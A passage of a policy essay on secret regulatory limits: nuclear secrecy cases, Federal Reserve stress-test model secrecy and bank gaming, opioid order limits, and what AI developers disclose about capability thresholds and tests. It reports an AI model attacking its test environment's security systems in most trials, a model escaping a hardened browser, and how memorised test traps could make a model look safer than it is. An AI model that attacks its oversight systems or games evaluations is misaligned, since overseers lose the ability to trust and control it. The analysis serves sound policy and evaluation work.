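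Hiding a whole field can also draw attention to it. In April 1940 American physicists agreed to stop publishing work that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. Early in 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that leading nuclear researchers had stopped publishing in American and British journals. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project. A foreign laboratory might likewise notice if papers on a promising AI method suddenly stopped.

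The Act restricts private citizens less than its definition of Restricted Data suggests. Disclosing such data is a crime under the main provisions only if the person intends to harm the United States or help another country, or has reason to believe the data will be used that way. Energy Department officials told the committee that private citizens may possess Restricted Data and need not submit their own work for clearance. By 1980 the only reported prosecutions for disclosure had involved espionage. But the government can ask a judge to stop a disclosure before it happens.

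### The injunction against The Progressive

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Energy Department an article about the hydrogen bomb and asked the department to check the technical details. The government did not claim that the author, a freelance writer named Howard Morland, had seen classified documents. But officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

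On 26 March Judge Robert Warren forbade the magazine to publish the technical parts. He explained in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) that the article contained ideas he could not find in the public record. He doubted that anyone could build a bomb from it, but thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and build one sooner. This is close to Bostrom's attention hazard, because even facts that were already public became more useful once Morland had selected and combined them.

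Warren's main argument was that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it might help to cause a nuclear war, which no court could undo. Supporters of an AI ban could make the same argument about research that might lead to superintelligence. But this reasoning favours censorship whenever officials can describe a terrible enough outcome, even if publication would make that outcome only slightly more likely.

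The magazine's lawyers also argued that the law was too vague, because it gave citizens no fair notice of what was restricted and what had been declassified. Warren held that the law was clear enough as applied to the magazine. Officials had told the editors before publication that the article contained Restricted Data. Morland had received no such warning while he was researching it.

According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, when the magazine later asked Warren to lift his order, he answered with a classified opinion that the defendants were not allowed to read.

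### How the secret came out

The government helped to confirm the secret by going to court to protect it. The Energy Department normally refused to say whether articles about weapon design were accurate. But to persuade Warren that this one was dangerous, the government submitted public statements from experts, and Defense Secretary Harold Brown swore that the article was broadly correct. Several weapons scientists complained that these statements should have been classified. An agency that sued to suppress a paper on a banned AI method would likewise confirm the paper's value.

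Other people then disclosed much of the same material. Four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain about the government's own disclosures. The Energy Department classified their letter, but newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the bomb in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper printed it in September.

The government then dropped the case, and the Seventh Circuit dismissed *United States v. Progressive, Inc* on 1 October 1979. *The Progressive* published the article in November. In a settlement the following year, the government agreed to release about 95 percent of the secret court papers. It prosecuted nobody, but the magazine had spent about $250,000 on its defence.

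No higher court decided whether the government may stop a citizen from publishing nuclear information he pieced together himself, or whether the Act gives people like Morland enough warning. The notes to Article VIII of the draft AI treaty cite the case for this reason. Warren's decision is a weak precedent because it was only a preliminary ruling by a trial judge.

The Energy Department told Congress in 1980 that the Act had worked well because the court had enforced it. Representative Paul McCloskey disagreed, since the article had come out anyway. He asked the department's lawyer, Eric Fygi, whether the threat of using the Act mattered more than the Act itself, and Fygi said it might well. If so, the Act mainly restrains people who are careful or cannot afford a lawsuit. A secret compute limit has the same main weakness.

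### KMS Fusion

Unlike Morland, who was looking for a secret, Keith Brueckner was looking for a source of energy. A physicist in San Diego who had once advised the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, he became convinced in the late 1960s that lasers could produce power by setting off fusion in small pellets of fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, showed no interest in his ideas, according to Scienceline, and he eventually took them to the businessman Keeve Siegel, who funded a private company, KMS Fusion.

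In *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008), Brueckner recalls that officials told him in 1969 that his work was classified and that he had to stop. He and Siegel appealed to the commission, which let the company go ahead under secrecy rules. Brueckner says the delay lasted only a few months and that the officials were fair, though Wellerstein notes that letters from the time suggest more conflict.

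The secrecy also affected competition. In 1972 scientists at a government laboratory published a paper on laser fusion that discussed things Brueckner had been unable to mention in his. He was upset because the government controlled what both he and his rivals could publish. An AI agency that ran its own laboratory, or relied on a favoured company for advice, would face the same conflict of interest.

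Brueckner had applied for a patent on his fuel pellets in July 1970. That October the government put the application under a secrecy order, which lasted four years. The Patent Office then refused the patent because it thought the invention might count as an atomic weapon. An appeals court overruled the office in 1980, and the patent was granted in 1981. By then Brueckner had long since left KMS, mainly because the physics was much harder than he had expected. The company had become a government contractor, as GAO's *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc., in the Department of Energy's Laser* (1978) describes.

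The KMS case shows that officials applied the secrecy rules to privately funded research. It is a less clear example of an outsider unknowingly breaking a secret rule, because Brueckner knew how hydrogen bombs worked and could guess that his research might be sensitive. Secrecy News first reported that the government had classified privately generated information only once, when it classified a uranium enrichment method called SILEX. It corrected this after one official recalled a similar case involving another enrichment technology and a former official recalled KMS. Both were speaking from memory, so there may have been other cases.

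### Warning people before they reach the line

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission tried a partial solution. It published a notice asking "any person" working on isotope separation, the step that enriches uranium, to contact it once a method had worked, so that it could explain privately what was secret. The notice revealed little, since everyone already knew that uranium enrichment was sensitive, and it let the commission warn researchers it didn't know that they were getting close to secret information.

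An inventor who followed the notice could still spend years on a project before learning that he could not publish it. Compensation was uncertain. By 1980, the board that handled compensation for nuclear inventions had considered 40 claims, only two of which involved patent secrecy orders. It rejected one, and the other was settled for $120,000.

Cryptographers had a similar problem with the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and did not want certain research on codes published. The House committee summed up the agency's message to authors as "We'd rather you didn't publish this, but we can't tell you why". Wallerstein (1982), in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, describes a trial system in which authors could voluntarily submit their papers to the agency. If they disagreed with its verdict, they could appeal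 to a committee of five. The agency chose two of the members, and the president's science adviser chose the other three. However, researchers who had never heard of the system would get no warning from it.

An AI agency could publish a notice naming broad fields, such as training across many sites, and ask researchers to call the agency before they go further. It would have to reach many more strangers than a nuclear agency does, because few people can test a new way of enriching uranium, while a student with a rented chip can test a new way of training an AI model in an afternoon.

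## Limits hidden from the businesses they bind: bank stress tests and opioid sales

American nuclear plants are told the secret standard they have to meet, but the country's largest banks knew less about theirs. For most of the past fifteen years, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, tested them annually with models whose details it kept secret. American pharmacies still aren't allowed to know how much of an opioid painkiller their suppliers will sell them. Banks and pharmacies can both profit by getting close to their limits, so they resemble AI companies more than airports and power plants do.

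### How the stress test sets a bank's capital

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that shareholders would lose before depositors lost anything. Regulators express it as a percentage of the bank's assets, counting riskier assets more heavily. Each year the Fed invents a severe recession and uses its own models to estimate how far this percentage would fall at each large bank. In 2026 it planned to test 32 banks against a global recession with added stress in property and corporate debt markets, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed finalizes annual stress test scenarios for large banks* (2026).

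The first test, in 2009, was an emergency measure to restore confidence during the financial crisis. Regulators examined 19 institutions and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, was then at the Treasury and later led the Fed's supervision of banks. As Barr (2025) explains in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, the results have fed directly into each bank's capital requirement since 2020, through a figure called the stress capital buffer:

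Buffer = fall in the capital ratio during the test + one year of planned dividends

The buffer cannot be lower than 2.5 percent. Suppose a bank's ratio falls from 13 percent to 9.6 percent in the test, and its dividends would use up another 0.6 points. Its buffer is 3.4 + 0.6 = 4.0 percent. The bank adds this to a basic minimum of 4.5 percent, so it has to keep its ratio at or above 8.5 percent or accept limits on dividends and bonuses. The very largest banks need a higher ratio.

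The Fed announces each bank's buffer, so no bank breaks the rule unknowingly. But because part of the stress test was secret, a bank could not work out how its next decision, such as lending more to hotels, would change its buffer a year later.

The Fed published the recession scenario, the results for each bank and an outline of its methods. In 2019 it began to release more of the equations and to show how its models would treat hypothetical loan portfolios. It still withheld enough detail that a bank could not run its own loans through the full calculation.

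### Why officials feared known models

In a 2016 speech Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, said that banks with the Fed's full stress test models would fit their portfolios to them and take risks where the models worked badly. Suppose the Fed's model predicts a 4 percent loss on all commercial property loans, but a bank knows that its hotel loans would lose 10 percent. If it had the model, the bank could replace its safer property loans with hotel loans and collect the higher interest without holding extra capital.

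Barr describes how some banks gamed the test in the late 2010s by buying "macro hedges", contracts that paid out in a deep recession much like the one in the test. The hedges cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, and they were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. But they lasted only a short time, so a bank would have had to keep renewing them as a real recession approached, when the price would have become prohibitive.

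Barr presents this as an example of what full disclosure would bring. It is also evidence that secret models don't prevent gaming, because the banks bought the hedges while the Fed was still withholding much of its models. The banks only needed to know what sort of recession to expect. Supervisors eventually dealt with the hedges, which shows that officials can catch some gaming after it happens.

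### A bank that knows the model and a bank that does not

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020), the earliest formal analysis of the question, treats it as a game between one bank and one regulator. The bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. It knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only an estimate from its model. The bank always prefers the risky asset because other people would bear part of any loss. The risky asset is better for society only if it would be worth enough in a crisis.

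A bank that chooses the safe asset always passes the test. A bank that chooses the risky asset passes only if the model's estimate is above a pass mark. If it fails, the regulator makes it switch to the safe asset, and the failure costs it an amount c. If it passes, it gains u. When p is the bank's chance of passing, it invests if:

p × u − (1 − p) × c ≥ 0

In other words, p has to be at least c / (u + c).

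If the regulator shows the bank the estimate before the bank chooses, p is either 1 or 0. The bank then ignores its own, better information and invests whenever the estimate is high enough, even if it knows that the asset would collapse in a crisis.

If the regulator hides the estimate, the bank has to judge its chances of passing from what it knows about the asset. It avoids a bad asset because it will probably fail, but it may also avoid a sound asset that the model might underrate. Secrecy therefore discourages useful investment as well as gaming, because the bank fears failing.

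To compare the two effects, suppose that 300 banks each consider one risky investment. A hundred of the investments are bad, a hundred fair and a hundred good, and each bank knows which kind it has. A bank gains $1 million if its investment passes and loses $2 million if it fails.

| Investment | Value to society if it goes ahead | Chance of passing a hard test | Chance of passing an easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
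| Bad | −$2 million | 30% | 45% |
| Fair | $2 million | 55% | 75% |
| Good | $3 million | 85% | 95% |

Under the hard test, if the regulator publishes its model, banks go ahead with the investments that will pass, which are 30 bad, 55 fair and 85 good ones. Society gains −60 + 110 + 255 = $305 million. If the model is secret, a bank will risk failing only if its chance of passing is at least 2 / (1 + 2), or 67 percent, so only banks with good investments try. This eliminates the 30 bad investments but also the 55 fair ones, and society's gain falls to $255 million.

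With the easy test, banks with fair investments have a 75 percent chance of passing and are willing to try even if they can't see the model. Banks with bad investments have a 45 percent chance and still aren't willing to try.

| Test | Gain to society, model published | Gain to society, model secret |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | $305 million | $255 million |
| Easy | $345 million | $435 million |

Publication is better if the regulator must use the hard test, but a regulator that can also make the test easier does best by keeping its model secret. Leitner and Williams prove that, in their basic model, full secrecy is always better than full disclosure if the regulator can set the pass mark freely.

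The bank knows the pass mark in every version of the game; only the model's estimate is hidden. Like Manes's conditions, the result therefore supports hiding an AI test's questions more than hiding its pass mark. The result also depends on the bank knowing more than the regulator about its own asset. An AI developer often lacks that kind of knowledge about a project before training, so fear of failing a secret test would make it cautious without helping it tell a dangerous project from a harmless one.

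### When partial disclosure is best

Secrecy deters banks less when failing the test costs them less. If failing costs a bank only $0.5 million instead of $2 million, the bank will invest when its chance of passing is at least 33 percent. With the easy test, even the banks with bad investments will then invest, so hiding the model achieves nothing and society gains the same $345 million as under publication. Returning to the hard test would deter those banks, but the regulator would then mistakenly reject 45 fair investments and 15 good ones. Society would gain $365 million in total.

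The regulator can do better by keeping the easy test and privately telling a bank if its investment has a very high estimate. Suppose 20 of the bad investments, 40 of the fair ones and 70 of the good ones have such estimates. All 130 of these banks go ahead. The other banks hear nothing, which discourages only those with bad investments. Of the 80 bad investments left, 25 would pass, a 31 percent chance, so their banks give up. The remaining fair investments have a 58 percent chance of passing and the good ones an 83 percent chance, so their banks go ahead. In total, 20 bad, 75 fair and 95 good investments go ahead, and society gains −40 + 150 + 285 = $395 million.

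Some disclosure can therefore be best when banks have little to fear from failing or are eager to take risks. The regulator in this example has to let some bad investments through, which is easier to accept because the harm from each is limited. In the version published in the Journal of Finance, Leitner and Williams (2023) likewise mention cases in which banks are eager for risk or capital shortfalls are not very costly. An AI agency could hardly accept the same trade-off if one of the 20 mistakes might be a superintelligence.

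The case for secrecy weakens when banks differ widely and the regulator must give them all the same test. Suppose that half of the 300 banks lose nothing by failing the test, while failing would ruin the rest. If the regulator uses the easy test and hides its model, the banks with nothing to lose take every gamble and the others take none. Society then gets about $173 million, half of the $345 million it would get if the regulator published the model. AI developers probably differ in this way too.

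Leitner and Williams also assume that the bank takes the test only once. Real banks take it every year and see everyone's results, so they can learn about a secret model by comparing their guesses with the results. The assumption that the regulator will keep its promise to fail some banks is also fragile. The best secret test sometimes rejects an investment that the regulator itself estimates to be worthwhile, because banks would otherwise stop fearing the test. A regulator might find that hard to defend to the bank or to a judge.

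### The lawsuit and the proposal to publish

Banks complained for years that they could prepare carefully and still fail unexpectedly. In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would change the stress test. Later that month, trade groups representing banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs sued the Fed anyway, according to newmoney's *Fed*. They argued that the Fed should publish drafts of its models and scenarios for public comment. Hintze (2026) adds that they blamed the opaque models for volatile results.

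In response, the Fed proposed in April 2025 to average each bank's results over two years, so that one bad test would matter less. On 24 October it proposed to publish the models. According to a staff memo from the Federal Reserve (2025), the documents would generally include the equations, variables and coefficients of every model, along with its limitations and the alternatives staff had considered. Each year the public would also be able to comment on the scenarios and on important changes to the models.

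American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* reported that the proposal passed by six votes to one and that the Fed released the models with it. Anyone who thought publishing the models was a mistake could therefore object only after they were public.

Publication gives banks predictability and gives outsiders a chance to find errors. In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, Kupiec argues that little is known about the accuracy of supervisors' models because outsiders cannot check them. He uses data from the 2008 crisis to show how inaccurate, secret models could lead banks to misallocate money. Publication also helped correct the chip limits by letting outsiders find errors.

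### Barr's dissent

Barr cast the only vote against. In his speech a month earlier, he had compared full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". He also disputed that banks were uninformed, since they received a long description of the methods every year and the Fed phased in important changes over two years.

In his formal dissent, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), Barr makes ten objections, several of them about gaming the tests. He expected banks to move into assets whose risks the models underestimated. He also expected "window dressing", in which a bank makes its accounts look safer for the date of the test and then changes them back. He warned that if every bank favoured the same assets, they would all be exposed to the same shock.

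Public comments could push the requirements down. A bank will object to a model that overstates its losses but not to one that understates them, so if the Fed acts on every complaint, it will correct only the errors that cost banks money. Public consultation over an AI threshold might be less one-sided, since groups worried about superintelligence would also comment, but companies would know more about the technical details than those groups.

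Barr also feared that a long yearly procedure would stop the Fed from changing its models quickly. He pointed to the official stress tests of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge American mortgage companies. Those tests had become formulaic before the 2008 crisis and missed the growing danger.

The largest number in Barr's statement comes from new models for credit, market and operational losses, which the Fed proposed at the same time as it published them. He said they would have raised the banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or about $115 billion, in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected a change in how it projects banks' revenue to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new revenue model would rely partly on the industry's own estimates. Either way, the $115 billion measures the effect of more lenient models, which the Fed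 could also have adopted in secret. According to Barr, the proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much.

He thought the Fed should have asked for comments on whether to publish its models before publishing them, since it could not take them back. An AI agency would have the same problem with a list of forbidden techniques. It could keep its limits secret at first and publish them later, but after that it could make them secret again only by changing them.

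As an alternative, Barr suggested separating the test from the capital requirement. The Fed would set the requirement by an ordinary public rule, at a fixed level for most banks, and raise it enough to make up for the missing buffer. It could then keep its models secret and use the test to learn which banks were in danger. In Dan-Cohen's terms, the requirement would be a conduct rule and the test would guide officials. A fixed requirement fits each bank less well than an individual one, so Barr would let the Fed impose a special requirement in exceptional cases. That would bring back some of the uncertainty, though for fewer banks.

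### The outcome by late 2026

In February 2026 the Fed decided to leave every bank's buffer unchanged until 2027, when it could use models that took the public's comments into account. Barr (2026) dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, objecting that the Fed was freezing the buffers at outdated levels. He saw this as the stagnation he had predicted. The delay shows that publication took time, but one pause while the Fed changes its whole system is weak evidence that the models will be slow to change afterwards.

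Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported that the banks' total capital fell by less in the 2026 test than in any other since the 2020 reforms.

On 30 September the Fed adopted the final rules, again by six votes to one (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will now invite comments each year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. It will test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks and count whichever hurts each bank more, which should make it harder to prepare for only one. It will start averaging results in 2028. The Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in requirements by about half without much effect on the total (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*). Barr said the test would no longer be credible.

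The trade groups told a federal court in Ohio on 3 December that they were dropping their case (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*), so no judge decided whether the Fed had been allowed to keep the models secret. It is also too early to know whether banks will game the published models, because the first buffers based on them are due in 2027.

### Limits on pharmacies' orders

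Opioid wholesalers hide more from their customers than the Fed ever hid from banks. Three companies, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), deliver most of the medicines that American pharmacies sell. Federal rules have long required wholesalers to watch for suspicious orders of controlled drugs, medicines the law restricts because people misuse them. The rules describe suspicious orders as those of unusual size, frequency or pattern, and leave the wholesaler to decide what is unusual.

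States and local governments sued the three companies for supplying pharmacies with far more opioids than their communities could need. In 2022 the companies settled most of these cases for up to $21 billion over 18 years. They also agreed to set data-based limits on pharmacies' orders for ten years (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

According to a joint letter to customers on AmerisourceBergen's website, a statistical model sets a separate limit for each pharmacy and each controlled ingredient. If an order takes the pharmacy over the limit, the distributor will generally refuse to ship it. The distributor will also report the order as suspicious to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency that polices these drugs, and to any state that has asked for such reports.

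The settlement forbids the distributors to give a pharmacy specific information about its limits or how they calculate them. They may not warn it that its orders are approaching a limit or suggest that it ask for a higher one. The pharmacy can still ask for an increase on its own initiative if it explains why it needs one. The *Distributor Settlement Agreement* (2022) applies to the distributors' work at pharmacies and corporate offices as well as in warehouses, so a sales representative visiting a pharmacy may not disclose its limits either.

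Chains get slightly better treatment than independent pharmacists, who have no headquarters to call. A distributor may send reports on individual pharmacies to a chain's headquarters to help the staff there keep drugs off the black market.

The reason for the ban is fairly clear from the lawsuits that led to it. The plaintiffs had accused distributors of warning pharmacies when they were close to their limits and then raising the limits so that nobody lost a sale. A corrupt pharmacy that knew its limit could also order exactly that amount every month. The settlement also aims to weaken the distributors' motive by barring them from paying sales staff according to their sales of controlled drugs and by allowing only staff who work on preventing misuse to set the limits.

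Even so, a limit is hard to hide from a business that runs into it. Suppose a pharmacy orders an opioid in batches of 500 tablets, and its distributor secretly limits it to 5,200 a month. If the distributor ships ten batches and blocks the eleventh, the owner learns that the limit is between 5,000 and 5,500. An AI developer could find a secret limit in a similar way from an agency's answers, but the pharmacist takes a bigger risk with each attempt, because the DEA hears about it. So the limit stays secret mainly from pharmacies that never come near it, which officials have the least reason to worry about.

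A pharmacy could once have avoided a limit by splitting its orders among several distributors, much as some bank customers split their cash deposits. The settlement makes this much harder by requiring the three companies to set up a shared clearinghouse, which gives all of them and state regulators combined data on where the drugs go. The clearinghouse would work just as well if pharmacies knew their limits.

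### What happened to pharmacies and patients

The public evidence of harm is mostly testimony. In the spring of 2023, The New York Times and Bloomberg News published accounts from pharmacists who said distributors had cut off their orders for controlled medicines. The complaints went well beyond opioids, since the limits also apply to drugs such as Adderall, for attention deficit disorder, and Xanax, for anxiety. Patients said they had trouble filling legitimate prescriptions.

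These accounts are believable, because the distributors wrote in their own letter that they will block orders over the limit. But the accounts do not show how many patients went without medicine, or how often the limit was the cause. Pharmacists who have had trouble are also more likely to talk to a reporter than those who haven't.

Other changes at the time would have had similar effects. The Food and Drug Administration announced a national shortage of Adderall in October 2022, a few months after the settlement took effect, and said that a manufacturer was having production delays. A pharmacist who could not get the drug that winter may not have known whether the delays or the limit caused the problem, since the distributor was not allowed to discuss the limit. Doctors had also been prescribing fewer opioids for about a decade. Pharmacies had signed their own settlements, which the Congressional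 Research Service says require them to check prescriptions for warning signs. A pharmacist might have turned a patient away because of that rule rather than the limit.

Blocked orders would be the best measure. Distributors have to report them, and the clearinghouse holds data on shipments, so regulators could compare pharmacies that hit a limit with similar ones that didn't. The comparison would show how much medicine the limits stopped and, with patients' records, what happened to the people who needed it. It wouldn't count orders that pharmacists were too nervous to place.

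A distributor has good reason to set low limits, because shipping too much risks a new lawsuit and shipping too little risks only an angry customer. A pharmacist who might be reported to the DEA has good reason to order less than the limit allows. If the owner in the example stopped at 4,000 tablets to be safe, her patients would go without up to 1,200 tablets a month that the distributor was willing to sell. No record would show this shortfall, because the distributor would not have blocked an order.

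### Evidence that firms stay too far below a hidden limit

According to Barr, banks complained that the secret test's unpredictability made them hold more capital and commit to smaller payments to shareholders than they would have chosen. Banks had an obvious interest in saying so, but Barr, who opposed publication, agrees about how they behave. One of his objections was that publication would lead banks to shrink their "management buffers", the extra capital they keep above the requirement. If he is right, banks hold some of that extra capital because they cannot predict the test.

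Research on another rule offers some support. Leitner and Williams cite a 2016 study by Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino, whose evidence suggests that banks reduced their home lending because they were unsure how the government would regulate "qualified mortgages". The banks were unsure because officials had not yet settled the rule, not because officials were hiding it. But a bank that doesn't know which loans will count as acceptable has much the same problem in either case.

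The evidence that cautious firms hold back is reasonably good for banks and plausible for pharmacies, but none of these studies and statements estimates how much lending or medicine people lost because a finished limit was secret.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that they want firms to stay well below the limit. A bank with spare capital is more likely to survive a crisis that nobody predicted, and a crisis costs the public far more than a somewhat smaller dividend. Large banks have raised their capital ratios from about 5 percent to 12 percent or more since the financial crisis, and Barr says the stress test contributed directly. He is probably right, but regulators also raised the basic requirements over the same period, and nobody has shown how much of the increase came from keeping the models secret. The macro hedges are better evidence for secrecy, since they show that banks will exploit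 whatever part of a test they can predict.

The same defence is weaker for the drug limits. Distributors did ship enormous quantities of opioids to pharmacies that should have worried them, so strict limits make sense. But there seems to be no public evidence on whether hiding the number from the pharmacy achieves anything beyond what is achieved by blocking the order, sharing the data and keeping sales staff out of the decision. American overdose deaths fell by about a quarter in 2024, but most of the deaths involved illegally made fentanyl, which wholesalers don't supply.

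Caution also harms different people in each case. If a bank holds too much capital, its shareholders lose some income and a few borrowers pay more or can't get loans. If a pharmacist orders too little, a patient in pain may have to drive to several other pharmacies, which may also be ordering less to avoid limits they can't see.

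## What AI developers and AI laws publish and withhold today

AI developers choose most of their own limits, and the public sees only part of them, whereas banks and pharmacies must follow limits that others set and hide from them. The largest American developers publish policies that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and promise stronger safeguards once a model has them. Crossing these capability thresholds is not illegal, so the policies are not a prohibition. But they are the closest existing thing to an AI limit based on capability, and anyone drafting a ban would probably start from them.

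### Thresholds in words

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It describes them in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety document released with those models. A model at the first threshold, CB-1, could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". A model at the second, CB-2, could functionally replace the rare experts whom a team needs to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and admitted to "some uncertainty" about this.

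Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same verdict on its next model, Claude Opus 5.5, judging it to be below CB-2. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and "did not improve on several of the weaknesses we considered disqualifying". The paragraph on this decision does not show how far below CB-2 the model is, give a score that would have changed the verdict, or state what Anthropic left out.

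Anthropic does put a number on one of its other thresholds, which is a sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI development that it can attribute to AI. Its internal measures did not show such a doubling for Opus 5.5. Outsiders know the threshold but don't have the measurements, and Anthropic has to judge how much of any acceleration AI caused.

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development as well. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical for cyberattacks. On 1 September it confirmed this in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

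- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Neither condition specifies how many systems are "many" or how well protected they must be. OpenAI based its verdict on public tests, private tests and expert judgement. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. In the expert assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system, neither of which OpenAI named. OpenAI promised to share "more details about our safety, security and alignment testing" in the system card at launch. It had also found two new flaws during testing and was still reporting them to the software's maintainers,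 so it was presumably withholding some details only temporarily.

Even a numerical threshold leaves room for judgement when the developer applies it. A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because models had outgrown the test and it used simulated people instead of real ones. Those objections are sensible, but a company facing a ban would have a strong incentive to find similar ones to a test its model had failed, so someone else would have to decide whether to accept them.

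Publishing a threshold at least lets people see when it changes. In 2026 Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2 from models that significantly helped people trying to make such weapons to only those that functionally replace scarce human expertise. The Russian site iXBT reported the change in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). The new threshold looks harder to reach, since a model that saved a team of experts several months without replacing any of them might have crossed only the old one. If CB-2 had been in a classified annex, critics could not have objected to the change.

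### Why developers withhold their tests

Developers are less open about how they test than about their thresholds. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research institute Epoch AI, looked at how three companies tested for biological risk. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI found that outsiders could interpret only the results of these question sets, usually because some sample questions were public. The companies had not disclosed enough about their other evaluations to show what a result meant.

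Developers sometimes withhold test results. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google's short account of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro often amounted to "we are not going to tell you the results". He also found several cases of this in Anthropic's 150-page document.

One good reason to keep test questions private is contamination. If the questions and answers appear online, a developer may end up including them in the training data of its next model, which can then score well from memory. OpenAI worried about this with ExploitBench, so it built a private version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor.

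A model that has memorised the answers to a test of dangerous abilities will look more dangerous than it is, so the developer will err on the side of caution unless it is trying to hide an ability. On a test of behaviour, contamination can instead make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI gave its models very hard cyber tasks and left them a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attacked those systems in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. If a future model had read a full description of these traps during training, it might avoid them only because it recognised them, and a perfect score would then be little evidence of safe behaviour.

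The other good reason is that some marking schemes contain dangerous answers. Developers can reduce this hazard by testing with harmless stand-ins. One of Anthropic's tests for CB-2 asks a model to make predictions about the protein shell of AAV, a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Anthropic can describe this test without teaching anyone to improve a dangerous virus, but readers then have to trust that a model's skill with AAV indicates its skill with dangerous viruses.

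Neither reason covers everything that developers leave out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that all the companies' reports were weak on sample test material and on "elicitation conditions". These are the circumstances of a test, such as how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and whether its safety training was switched off. A weapon-maker would learn almost nothing from these details, but outside scientists need them because a low score from one attempt without tools is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

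### Claims that a model is below a threshold

A developer's claim to have crossed a threshold is easier to believe than a claim to have stayed below one. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and restricted its use, so it had little to gain by exaggerating the model's abilities. Its experts also needed only a few successful attacks to know that the model could carry them out. Testers can show that a model lacks an ability only if they have tried hard enough to bring it out, and a company that prefers a negative result has a reason to stop testing early.

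MCNAIR made a related objection in an independent review of Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1. The reviewers noted that the case for placing the model below CB-2 depended heavily on evaluations by people. To their knowledge, the last new automated test for that threshold was from May 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.8. Another laboratory cannot rerun human experts' judgement as it could an automated test, though such experts may well be the best judges of whether a machine can replace a human expert.

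A cryptographic commitment to the test and its pass mark would let outsiders check that nobody had changed the pass mark after seeing the score, but it would not show whether the testers had elicited the model's best performance.

A developer can also mislead the public without hiding anything, if it doesn't know the truth itself. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a report on the risks from its models that its filters against help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. An internal setting had disabled both the filters and the logs, so the company did not notice until April. About 50,000 contractors had held 133 million conversations there, according to the iXBT article. Anthropic had one of its models search them all and found 1,197 suspicious ones, 757 of which came from its own teams. It found no clear sign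 of malicious use. The company's previous risk report, in February, had not considered these platforms.

Anthropic also had its model Mythos 5 review the August report with access to internal documents. The review called the report mostly candid but objected that it omitted the most informative incident. Anthropic published this criticism and accepted it as fair, which is more open than most companies would be. The contents list in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* shows that the August report also covers other embarrassing episodes, including one in which AI agents had access to sensitive resources with no monitoring. But readers still don't know what happened in the omitted incident. A company's own model is also a weak substitute for an outside reviewer, since the company trained it and decides which documents it sees.

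### What the laws let companies remove

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks and explain how they assess models against them. It lets the companies choose the thresholds. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet those duties. Anthropic wrote a single compliance framework for the Californian law and the European code.

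| Rule | Grounds for withholding from the public | Duty to explain | Who can read the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
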